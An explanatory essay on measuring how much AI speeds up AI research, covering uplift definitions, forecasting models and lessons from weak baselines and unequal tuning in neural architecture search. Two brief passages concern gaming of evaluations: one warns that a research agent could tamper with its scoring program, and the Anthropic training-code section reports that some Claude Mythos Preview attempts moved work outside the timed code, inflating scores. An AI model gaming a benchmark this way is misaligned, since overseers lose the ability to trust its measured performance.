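# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

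## What an uplift figure claims and how forecasts use it

In AI research, uplift is the factor by which using AI multiplies research output. A figure of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a figure of 2 means that output doubles. The leading AI companies already use their existing systems to help build new ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who start using a new model before its public release, mainly for coding and other engineering work. Better AI may therefore speed up the research that produces still better AI, and many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on this feedback loop. For this reason, companies, forecasters and outside evaluators try to estimate uplift. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they are estimates of different quantities.

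### One working week, several figures

*Task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total output across all the kinds of work they do. *Overall research speedup* is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, assuming AI does not change how much computing power is available.

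A company could truthfully report several different speedups from the same AI system, depending on what it measures. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them writing code and 20 reading, choosing experiments, interpreting results and attending meetings. An AI system lets her write the same code, equally good, in a quarter of the time, so her task speedup is 4. Her usual week's work now takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours. If she fills the spare hours with the same mix of work, her output rises by a factor of 40/25, or 1.6. Suppose also that her company's last step from one model to the next took ten months, with five spent on work like hers and five waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. AI cuts the first five months to 5/1.6, or about 3.1, and leaves the other five unchanged. The step would then take about 8.1 months, an overall research speedup of 1.23.

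The middle figure depends on which mix of tasks it covers, because people do more coding when a tool makes it faster. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates uplift on the old tasks (the mix of work someone did before AI), uplift on the new tasks (the mix they choose once they have it) and uplift in the value of what they produce. If the invented researcher still codes for 20 hours a week, she produces four times as much code. Without AI, that new week's work would have taken her 80 + 20 = 100 hours, so her uplift on the new tasks is 100/40, or 2.5, compared with 1.6 on the old ones.

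The uplift in value normally lies between the two, and where exactly depends on how well extra code can stand in for the other things she does. A common formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives one answer. If coding takes up a share β of working time and code output rises by a factor M while nothing else improves, researcher uplift is

U = M^β

which for her is the square root of 4, or 2. METR (2026) put Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code output through the same formula and got 2.83.

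The gap between METR's three measures widens as the tool gets better. With a fivefold speedup on half of the working day, they come to gains of 67%, 124% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick. Such tasks raise uplift on new tasks but add little value. The order of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps them and dividing their time accordingly, and METR warns that the order can reverse when they don't.

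Going from one researcher's speedup to the whole field's means accounting for computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore separates the acceleration of research labour from the acceleration of progress. It also requires that people have first had a reasonable time, say six months, to fit the AI into their work, a condition many published figures lack. A figure from the week after a model's release may be too low because people have not yet learned to use the model.

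### The comparison that nobody can observe

Every uplift figure is a ratio of what researchers do with AI to what the same people, with the same computing power, would have done over the same period with no AI or with an older AI. This second quantity, the counterfactual, can't be observed, so every method uses a substitute for it.

One substitute is to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, asked language models to do this for each merged code contribution from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, assuming an experienced engineer. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built something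 else, which is the new-tasks problem again.

A sounder method is to randomly assign who works with AI, or which tasks allow it, and use the group without AI as the counterfactual. But people willing to work without AI can be hard to find. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more and more developers declined to take part in METR's second productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI decline, the measured speedup will be too low.

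An uplift figure can also compare a new model with an older one instead of with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because this speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, one would have to multiply it by Opus 4.6's own speedup on that task to get the speedup over no AI.

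An earlier period can also serve as the comparison, though it brings the same complication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent pace with its earlier one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the pace roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Researchers were already using AI in that earlier period, and many things other than AI can change at a company in two years. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

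### From a multiplier to a date

Suppose the field would need five years to reach some milestone without help from AI. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of *m*, reaching it takes 5/*m* years.

| Overall research speedup (*m*) | Years needed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.5 | 30 months |
| 3 | 1.7 | 40 months |

Errors in the uplift figure shift the forecast most when uplift is low. Mistaking an uplift of 1.2 for 2 misplaces the milestone by 20 months, while mistaking 2 for 3 misplaces it by 10. Using the wrong kind of uplift causes a larger error. Setting *m* to the invented researcher's task speedup of 4 shrinks five years to 15 months, whereas her company's actual speedup of 1.23 gives just over four years.

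In a pilot survey soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, about the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress. The survey measured progress in effective compute, the factor by which developers would have had to scale up an older model's computing power, using the methods of its day, to match a newer model. Participants gave the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold speedup. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

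Both groups then made forecasts on the assumption that evaluations had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%. Success on RE-Bench's day-long machine-learning engineering tasks would have given them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. The medians are rough because there were only eighteen participants, and some seem to have interpreted the question differently from others. Effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips, so a threefold acceleration in this sense is not quite the same as an *m* of 3, which holds computing power fixed. The forecasters thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and put more weight on better training methods.

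The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its dates more directly on uplift. For the period after AI takes over coding, its earlier model took the time human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next and divided it by a "progress multiplier", as in the 5/*m* calculation, but with an *m* that rose along the way. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and corrects a mistake in the earlier forecast of when AI would take over coding. That forecast had assumed that a permanent uplift of 2 would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignored that ideas get harder to find and that a field moving twice as fast reaches the hard ones sooner. This correction, together with lower estimates of uplift in the years before full coding automation, pushed the forecast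 back by about two years. The table above has the same flaw over long periods. It also errs in the opposite direction, because *m* will probably rise as the systems improve.

In its second-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred starting point. The simple version has three inputs, for which the group's Daniel Kokotajlo gives medians: coding uplift is 2 today, (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and uplift reaches 20 at the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Going from 2 to 20 means (uplift − 1) grows from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

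The dispute is over the first input. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and also weighs a survey of Anthropic employees whose answers averaged 4. The same calculation gives about 44 months with a starting value of 1.04 and 13 months with a starting value of 4. The full model also includes factors such as the limited supply of computing power for experiments, so a given coding uplift produces a smaller gain in overall progress.

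The group used to base its forecasts mainly on time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete. It now trusts them less because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full coding automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which comes from outside the group, similarly suggests that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow its forecast more than time horizons do.

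Better measurement may still not settle how AI progress will unfold. The report by Toner and colleagues came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off, and the report describes four possible paths. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of research, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. The second starts the same way, but the acceleration fades because each further improvement requires more than the last one provided. In the third, the parts of research that AI cannot do limit the overall speed, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In the fourth, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution,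 so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

A measured uplift of 1.2 today fits all four. Those who expect an explosion can treat a bottleneck as a temporary fault in the tools, and those who expect a plateau can reply that the tasks AI has taken over so far were the easy ones to specify and check. A sound figure can establish a forecast's starting point, which can shift the forecast by up to two and a half years, according to the AI Futures Project's calculation.

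### An earlier attempt to automate the work

Machine-learning researchers have tried to automate part of their own job before. AutoML automates the choices that go into a machine-learning system. It includes hyperparameter optimization, which searches for good training settings such as the learning rate, and neural architecture search (NAS), which searches for a good network design.

A neural architecture search (NAS) system has three parts. The search space is the set of designs its developers let it choose from; ten layers with four options each give about a million designs. The search method picks which designs to try, either at random, by imitating evolution, or by learning from earlier attempts. The evaluation scores each candidate, usually by training it and checking its accuracy on data kept out of training.

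Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made neural architecture search well known in 2017. They used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The system trained each design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and used the resulting accuracy as the controller's reward. After 12,800 candidates, the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, about the same as the best networks designed by people. The search used 800 graphics processors for about four weeks. Methods that needed less computation quickly followed, as did the hope that machines would soon design better networks than people could.

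That history is useful here because the claim had the same form as an uplift figure (a machine does part of a researcher's job, and a number measures how well) and because other researchers have had years to check the numbers. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Zoph and Le's controller could only describe networks, while an AI research agent isn't limited to designs listed in advance. An agent is a language model with tools that proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments in a loop. It can change the search space itself by rewriting the training method, changing the data or dropping the idea. It may therefore find things that no NAS system could have found, but it may also tamper with the program that scores it if it has access.

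How much this matters depends on the test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that most evaluations of such agents measure improvement on one fixed, narrow metric, and there the likeness to NAS is close. Their own study had no fixed metric. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since overtaken the Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol used in the study. Still, the agents of mid-2026 gained little from being free to work outside a fixed search space.

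Four failures recur in the NAS and AutoML literature. Researchers compared their searches with weak baselines and often left out the simplest one, random search through the same space. They used more trials, computing power and care to tune their own methods than to tune competing ones. They reused the same few benchmarks so often that their designs fit those benchmarks rather than the wider problem. They also published results that others could not reproduce, because they did not provide the code, the exact settings or enough repeat runs to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

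## Weak baselines

How good a search method looks depends on what its developers compare it with. A team that publishes a new architecture search method has usually also changed the search space and the training recipe. If the team compares its best network with an older one that had neither the new space nor the new recipe, the difference reflects all three changes, but readers tend to credit the search method.

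In a hypothetical example, an older network designed by hand labels 94% of test images correctly. A team builds a search space from parts that already work well, adopts a newer training recipe, and runs its search. The resulting network reaches 97.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. Changing one thing at a time shows where the gain came from. The old network reaches 96.2% when retrained with the new recipe, so the recipe accounts for 2.2 points. Networks picked at random from the new space and trained with the same recipe average 97%, so the space adds another 0.8. The search adds only the remaining 0.3 points, about a tenth of the gain, and the rest comes from people's choice of recipe and parts.

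Even 0.3 may be too high. The 97% comes from random sampling, which takes the average of the networks drawn. Random search draws networks the same way but keeps the best one. If accuracy in this space has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of ten random draws will average about 97.3%, and the team's search has done no better than random search with ten draws.

### Random search with a proper budget

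A random search baseline is too weak if it is allowed only a few draws. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found this problem in the papers behind two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS. The ENAS team had compared its search with a single random network, and the DARTS team had tried 8 random networks on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

Li and Talwalkar ran random search on the same two benchmarks with about as much computing power as DARTS used. One was CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Zoph and Le had used. The other was the Penn Treebank (PTB), a body of text on which researchers score language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

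Their first version used early stopping. It trained every random network for one pass through the data, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 passes. Full training took the DARTS team half a day of processor time per random network on PTB, and early stopping cut the average to nine minutes. This let random search try more than 300 networks on PTB and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

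The second version used weight sharing, a shortcut that ENAS and DARTS also use. All designs share one large set of weights, and each training step updates only the parts used by one randomly drawn design. The method then uses the shared weights to roughly score thousands of random designs, and fully trains the best one separately. This version differs from ENAS and DARTS mainly in choosing designs at random, so comparing it with them shows how much their more sophisticated ways of choosing help.

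| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as the DARTS team ran it | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 (best result only) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, repeated independently | 55.9 | 2.78 |

DARTS beat random search by 3.7 points of perplexity on PTB in the published figures. Adding early stopping to random search cuts that lead to 0.7 points, and adding weight sharing removes it. On CIFAR-10, the lead shrinks from 0.53 percentage points to 0.27 with early stopping and 0.09 with weight sharing. The last gap is about the size of the variation between training runs.

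The random searches need the same scrutiny. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the weight-sharing version in several steps before it scored this well, although they ran the early-stopping version with default settings. When they repeated the weight-sharing search on PTB with new seeds, perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, which would have put it behind DARTS. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave average errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. So DARTS probably did improve on random search on CIFAR-10, though by far less than it appeared to in the original comparison. On PTB, a hand-designed language model had already reached 54.4, better than anything the searches found.

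Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other researchers could repeat the published results. They took the 12 papers that introduced new NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018 and looked for the search code, the final evaluation code, a record of any extra tuning, and the random seeds. Six papers came with both kinds of code, one with the evaluation code only, and five with neither. None provided seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 exactly. For ENAS, Li and Talwalkar had both the code and the winning network and still couldn't match its published perplexity of 56.3. The DARTS team got 58.6 from the same network with its own training code.

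They suggested a better way to report such results, the "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much computing power random search needs to match the new method. A multiple of 1 means that the method saves no computing power. The multiple has the same form as an uplift figure, but anyone can run the counterfactual.

### When the average network is nearly as good

Random sampling is an easier opponent than random search. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, found that many methods struggled to beat even that. They tested eight methods on five sets of images. For each method and dataset they ran the search eight times, drew eight random networks from the method's own search space, and trained both groups with the method's own recipe. With the space and the recipe equal, any difference had to come from the search or from chance. They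 reported it as relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

Acc_m is the average accuracy of the networks that the method found, and Acc_r is the average accuracy of the random ones. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, by CNAS. Its random networks averaged about 93.2%, so RI = 100 × 0.69 / 93.2 = 0.74%. On the other four datasets CNAS scored −0.89, −1.06, −0.66 and −2.48, so the networks it found were less accurate on average than the random ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned most of these methods on CIFAR-10 and that the settings didn't carry over to the other datasets.

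The other methods did only a little better. Of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, 13 did worse than random sampling, and the average improvement across all 40 was 0.14%. PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets, by between 0.2% and 1.2%.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues drew 214 random networks from the DARTS search space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Many published methods that used the same training recipe scored within, or very close to, one standard deviation of the random average. Even a deliberately clumsy set of building blocks lowered the whole distribution by only 0.18 points. The designers of the space had fixed the network's overall wiring, and almost anything that fitted into it worked well.

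The training recipe mattered much more. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks with ten different recipes. The simplest was a 600-pass run. The fullest used 1,500 passes, a wider network, and added tricks such as blanking out part of each training image. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the two, over four times the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks scored 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

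In such a narrow space, a network can win by luck. Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice, with different seeds, and compared the two rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48. The two seeds put about 74% of pairs of networks in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing the seed shifted a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39.

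Relative improvement (RI) can also make a useful search look worthless. The best of the 214 networks from the DARTS space has an RI of only 0.55% over the average network, but it mislabels 2.44% of images instead of 2.97%, an 18% reduction in errors. (Part of that reduction is also luck, because the best of 214 scores partly reflects a good seed.) And a search can gain very little in a space where nearly every network works well. The results of Yang and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against the claim that these searches had produced the reported gains, but weaker evidence about how the same methods would do in a wider space with many bad designs.

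### The same test for language models

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. The system runs and scores each version, then puts some of the better ones into the prompt for the next attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, improved several mathematical bounds in 2025. These systems have many parts, including several language models, separate populations of programs and rules for choosing which programs to rewrite. Their developers have seldom compared them with simpler methods.

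Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two much simpler procedures. Independent random sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential conditioned sampling generates programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt also contains three programs picked at random from those in the previous round that ran without errors. After ten rounds, the procedure starts over. Neither procedure favours high-scoring programs during the search.

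AlphaEvolve isn't public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open system from the company Sakana AI, as their main comparison. They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave every method a budget of $20 per problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with few hints. ShinkaEvolve did poorly at its default settings, so they adjusted it to avoid a weak comparison, and its lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs.

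Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four. Both simple methods finished in one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time, so a second run could have changed some of the close results.

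AlphaEvolve's own results are harder to interpret. Sequential sampling equalled or beat them on four problems but did much worse on the 11-dimensional "kissing number" (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, sequential sampling 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap could come from either of these or from a better search.

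#### Who supplied the insight

Some of what looks like good search comes from knowledge that people put into the prompt. One of the nine problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for it contains the best known result, advice on where to put the larger circles and the name of a suitable software routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three out of three runs with this prompt and in one out of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the standard prompt one time in five.

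In a second test, Gideoni and colleagues gave the same expert prompt to their two simple methods, and both did worse than with the plain prompt. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. If so, giving every method this prompt would still favour ShinkaEvolve, which is why Gideoni and colleagues chose a plain one.

How people set up a problem can matter more than which search method they use. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible bound in an "uncertainty inequality", which limits how tightly one can confine a function and its Fourier transform at once. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by adjusting a few coefficients of a formula. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow more terms in the formula and keep the numbers easier to handle.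 All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482. On these rounded figures, rewriting the problem lowered the bound by roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old formulation had.

In this case people rewrote the problem. An agent free to do the same could achieve that larger gain, but a benchmark that fixes the formulation in advance can't measure it, and may therefore understate what the agent would contribute to real research.

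#### Agent designs, competitions and heuristics

Gideoni and colleagues also looked at the automated design of agents, in which a search writes a small program that calls a language model several times and combines the answers. The agents they studied solved problems from the American mathematics competition AIME. Researchers commonly score each candidate on 30 questions, asked three times each, and keep the winner. With so few questions, the winner is often just lucky. Every automatically designed agent scored more than ten percentage points lower on the 2025 questions used for testing than on the 2024 questions used for selection. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, which needs no search, lost only about five points and did better than all of the designed agents.

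The 2025 questions may be harder, which would explain some of the drop, but retesting on the 2024 questions also gave lower scores than those recorded during the search. After ten evaluations of each agent instead of three, the ShinkaEvolve design had a 49% chance of beating the one from random sampling, so neither was clearly better. Random sampling found a better agent when Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising candidates before choosing one. That agent performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

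Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling beat it on two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code. Feedback helped on these competitions, and so did seeing earlier programs. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from ALE-Bench, where each method could write 50 programs.

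These experiments used models from 2025 and small budgets. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and others as evidence that the result holds with larger budgets. In that paper, a very simple system rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

#### Simple and complex research agents

In a later comparison, *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, using a newer model, GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted every task three times, each time starting from working code, with 100 experiments to improve it. Agents normally come with their own code editors and other tools, which makes it hard to tell why one does better than another. Here all six used the same tools and model, and differed only in how they decided what to try next.

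The simplest method was Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score goes up. It improved results by an average of 0.192 of the full range of each task's metric. The most complex, The AI Scientist v2, explores a branching tree of ideas in four stages and logs its findings. It averaged 0.193. AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind strong game-playing programs, averaged 0.132 and won the fewest head-to-head comparisons.

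These averages combine kinds of task on which the agents ranked differently. Autoresearch did best where many small changes brought some improvement. It came sixth where most changes failed, because it discards any change that doesn't help at once. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent that starts like Autoresearch but explores several branches once progress stalls. It scored 0.208, the highest of all, but the lead is small and the idea came from the same 18 tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones. Removing the agents' own tools may also have hurt the complex agents more, if their developers had designed the tools and the search to work together.

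### A better search or a better model

The comparisons with language models show that an elaborate search adds little to simple use of the same model. They don't measure how much the model itself adds, so they don't support the conclusion that AI adds little to research. Random search in NAS involved no intelligence, but in the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues, "random" sampling means asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program. That baseline already contains nearly everything the model knows about mathematics and code.

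The two contributions multiply. If T₀ is the time a job takes without AI, T₁ the time with simple use of a model, and T₂ the time with an elaborate system around it, then

T₀ / T₂ = (T₀ / T₁) × (T₁ / T₂)

Suppose that simple prompting makes a job five times as fast and an elaborate system makes it a further 1.1 times as fast, for a total speedup of 5.5 times. Crediting the system's design with the whole speedup repeats the old NAS mistake. Reporting 1.1 as the uplift from AI is also wrong, because it leaves out the fivefold speedup from simple prompting.

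The mathematical problems give a rough idea of the first factor, because the AlphaEvolve paper lists the best bounds known before it. At $20 per problem, sequential sampling improved on four of those nine bounds, for circle packing, the uncertainty inequality, and two problems about placing points, and fell short of the other five. The model could hardly have remembered AlphaEvolve's answers, because its training data ended in January 2025, months before they appeared. People had stated each problem and written the program that checks the answers, and it isn't clear how hard anyone had worked on some of these bounds before. Still, the model contributed a good deal, since it beat four published records with no real search strategy.

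To measure the model's share properly, one can hold the task and the surrounding system fixed and change only the model.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic runs a test of this kind on its new models. It gives Claude code that trains a small language model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

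The baseline here is the starting code, and the size of the multiple depends on how slow that code is. If someone had first spent a day making the code 4 times as fast, the same final program would count as a speedup of 13 instead of 52. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not treat it as a speedup of real training runs or focus on the absolute number. The company argues that the multiple is instead useful for comparing models with one another, and with a person, on the same code.

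The argument is sound for comparisons between models. Dividing one model's speedup by another's cancels the starting time and leaves the ratio of their final running times. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, however slow the original was. But this only works if everything else stays the same, and the hardware did not. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the technical report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic explains that earlier runs used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the timings. In June 2026 the company repeated the test on a single type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model.

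| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup in the June 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 |

Some scores changed a lot in the rerun. Opus 4.7's rose 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 22 to 36. The Mythos 5 card also lists Mythos Preview's published figure as 42.42, but Mythos Preview's own card lists 51.91. The main finding holds, because Mythos Preview's code was still about 15 times as fast as Opus 4's in the rerun. Smaller differences between models in the original figures were much less reliable.

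The test also understated one model's ability in the rerun. Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, although its best attempts came close to the older model's best. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically did one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. An instruction to keep going might have raised its average. Some of Mythos Preview's attempts would have inflated its score, because they moved the real work outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic reports in that model's system card that it excluded such attempts from the score.

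Even when models start from the same code, their scores still depend partly on how much room that code leaves for improvement. Mythos 5's code ran only 1.14 times as fast as Mythos Preview's. Anthropic takes this to mean that the newer model is moderately better. The code could also be approaching the fastest speed the processor allows, in which case even a much better model would score only slightly higher.

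The comparison with a person is weaker than the one between models. Claude sped up the code by a factor of 52 and the person by a factor of 4, so Claude's code runs 13 times as fast, but this ratio compares the speed of two programs, not working times. Calculating a task speedup would require knowing how long Claude takes to reach a factor of 4, or how long the person would need to reach 52, and Anthropic reports neither. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 compared working times, so its factor of 1.8 is a task speedup, unlike Anthropic's 52. The 52 also comes from a single small program with an automatic check for every change. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview speeds up the company's overall progress by a factor of less than 2.

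## Unequal tuning

A comparison can use the right baseline and still mislead if nobody has tuned that baseline. Results in machine learning depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. People who invent a method spend weeks running and adjusting it. Then they run the older method, often with its default settings, and report the difference as progress. Some of that difference comes from the adjustment, which might have improved the older method just as much.

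Unequal tuning can happen without dishonesty, because researchers run a new method many times while inventing it. It can also distort measurements of uplift. An AI agent may get a hundred attempts to improve training code whose settings nobody has adjusted, which makes AI look more useful than it is. If researchers instead give an agent a hurried prompt and a small budget, then compare it with a procedure that people have refined for years, AI looks less useful than it is.

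### Older language models, tuned again

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and two newer language model designs with better published scores: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a design from Zoph and Le's architecture search. All three had about the same number of weights, and the same automatic tuner chose their learning rates and several other settings. For one LSTM, the tuner needed about 1,500 trials.

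| Design | Published perplexity, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Zoph and Le's design | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the LSTM went from last place to first. Tuning lowered its perplexity by 10.7 points on Penn Treebank, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for Zoph and Le's design. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained least because its inventors had already tuned it more. They call this extra tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

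They couldn't rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, where models predict text one character at a time, the LSTM and the RHN tied, and neither matched the score published by the RHN's inventors, who had trained it about ten times as long. The results are good evidence that the published ranking depended on tuning, and weaker evidence that the LSTM is the better design.

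Settings tuned on a different dataset can distort a comparison as much as default settings. An LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, about ten points worse than the same design tuned on Wikitext-2. Anyone who used the first LSTM as a baseline would have overstated a competing model's lead by about ten points.

### How the winner depends on the number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect after any given number of trials, instead of a single best score. Suppose each trial picks its settings at random, and call its score V. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. The expected best score is therefore

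E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

where the sum runs over all possible scores v, and the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly v. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from trials they have already run, so the calculation needs no new experiments.

For example, suppose an older method scores 80 with half of its settings and 82 with the other half. A newer, more sensitive method scores 70 with four-fifths of its settings and 90 with the rest. The formula gives 82 − 2 × 0.5^n for the older method and 90 − 20 × 0.8^n for the newer one.

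| Trials for each method | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 87.9 |

The older method scores higher with up to four trials, and the newer one scores higher with five or more. Two careful teams, one running three trials and the other ten, would therefore reach opposite conclusions. An unequal budget can also make a method look better when there is no real gain. For example, the newer method with ten trials beats itself with one trial by 13.9 points.

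Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal when they tuned two methods for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple older method, had the higher expected accuracy below about ten trials, and a neural network did better after that. But each trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Given equal time instead of equal trials, logistic regression would have had about 25 times as many trials.

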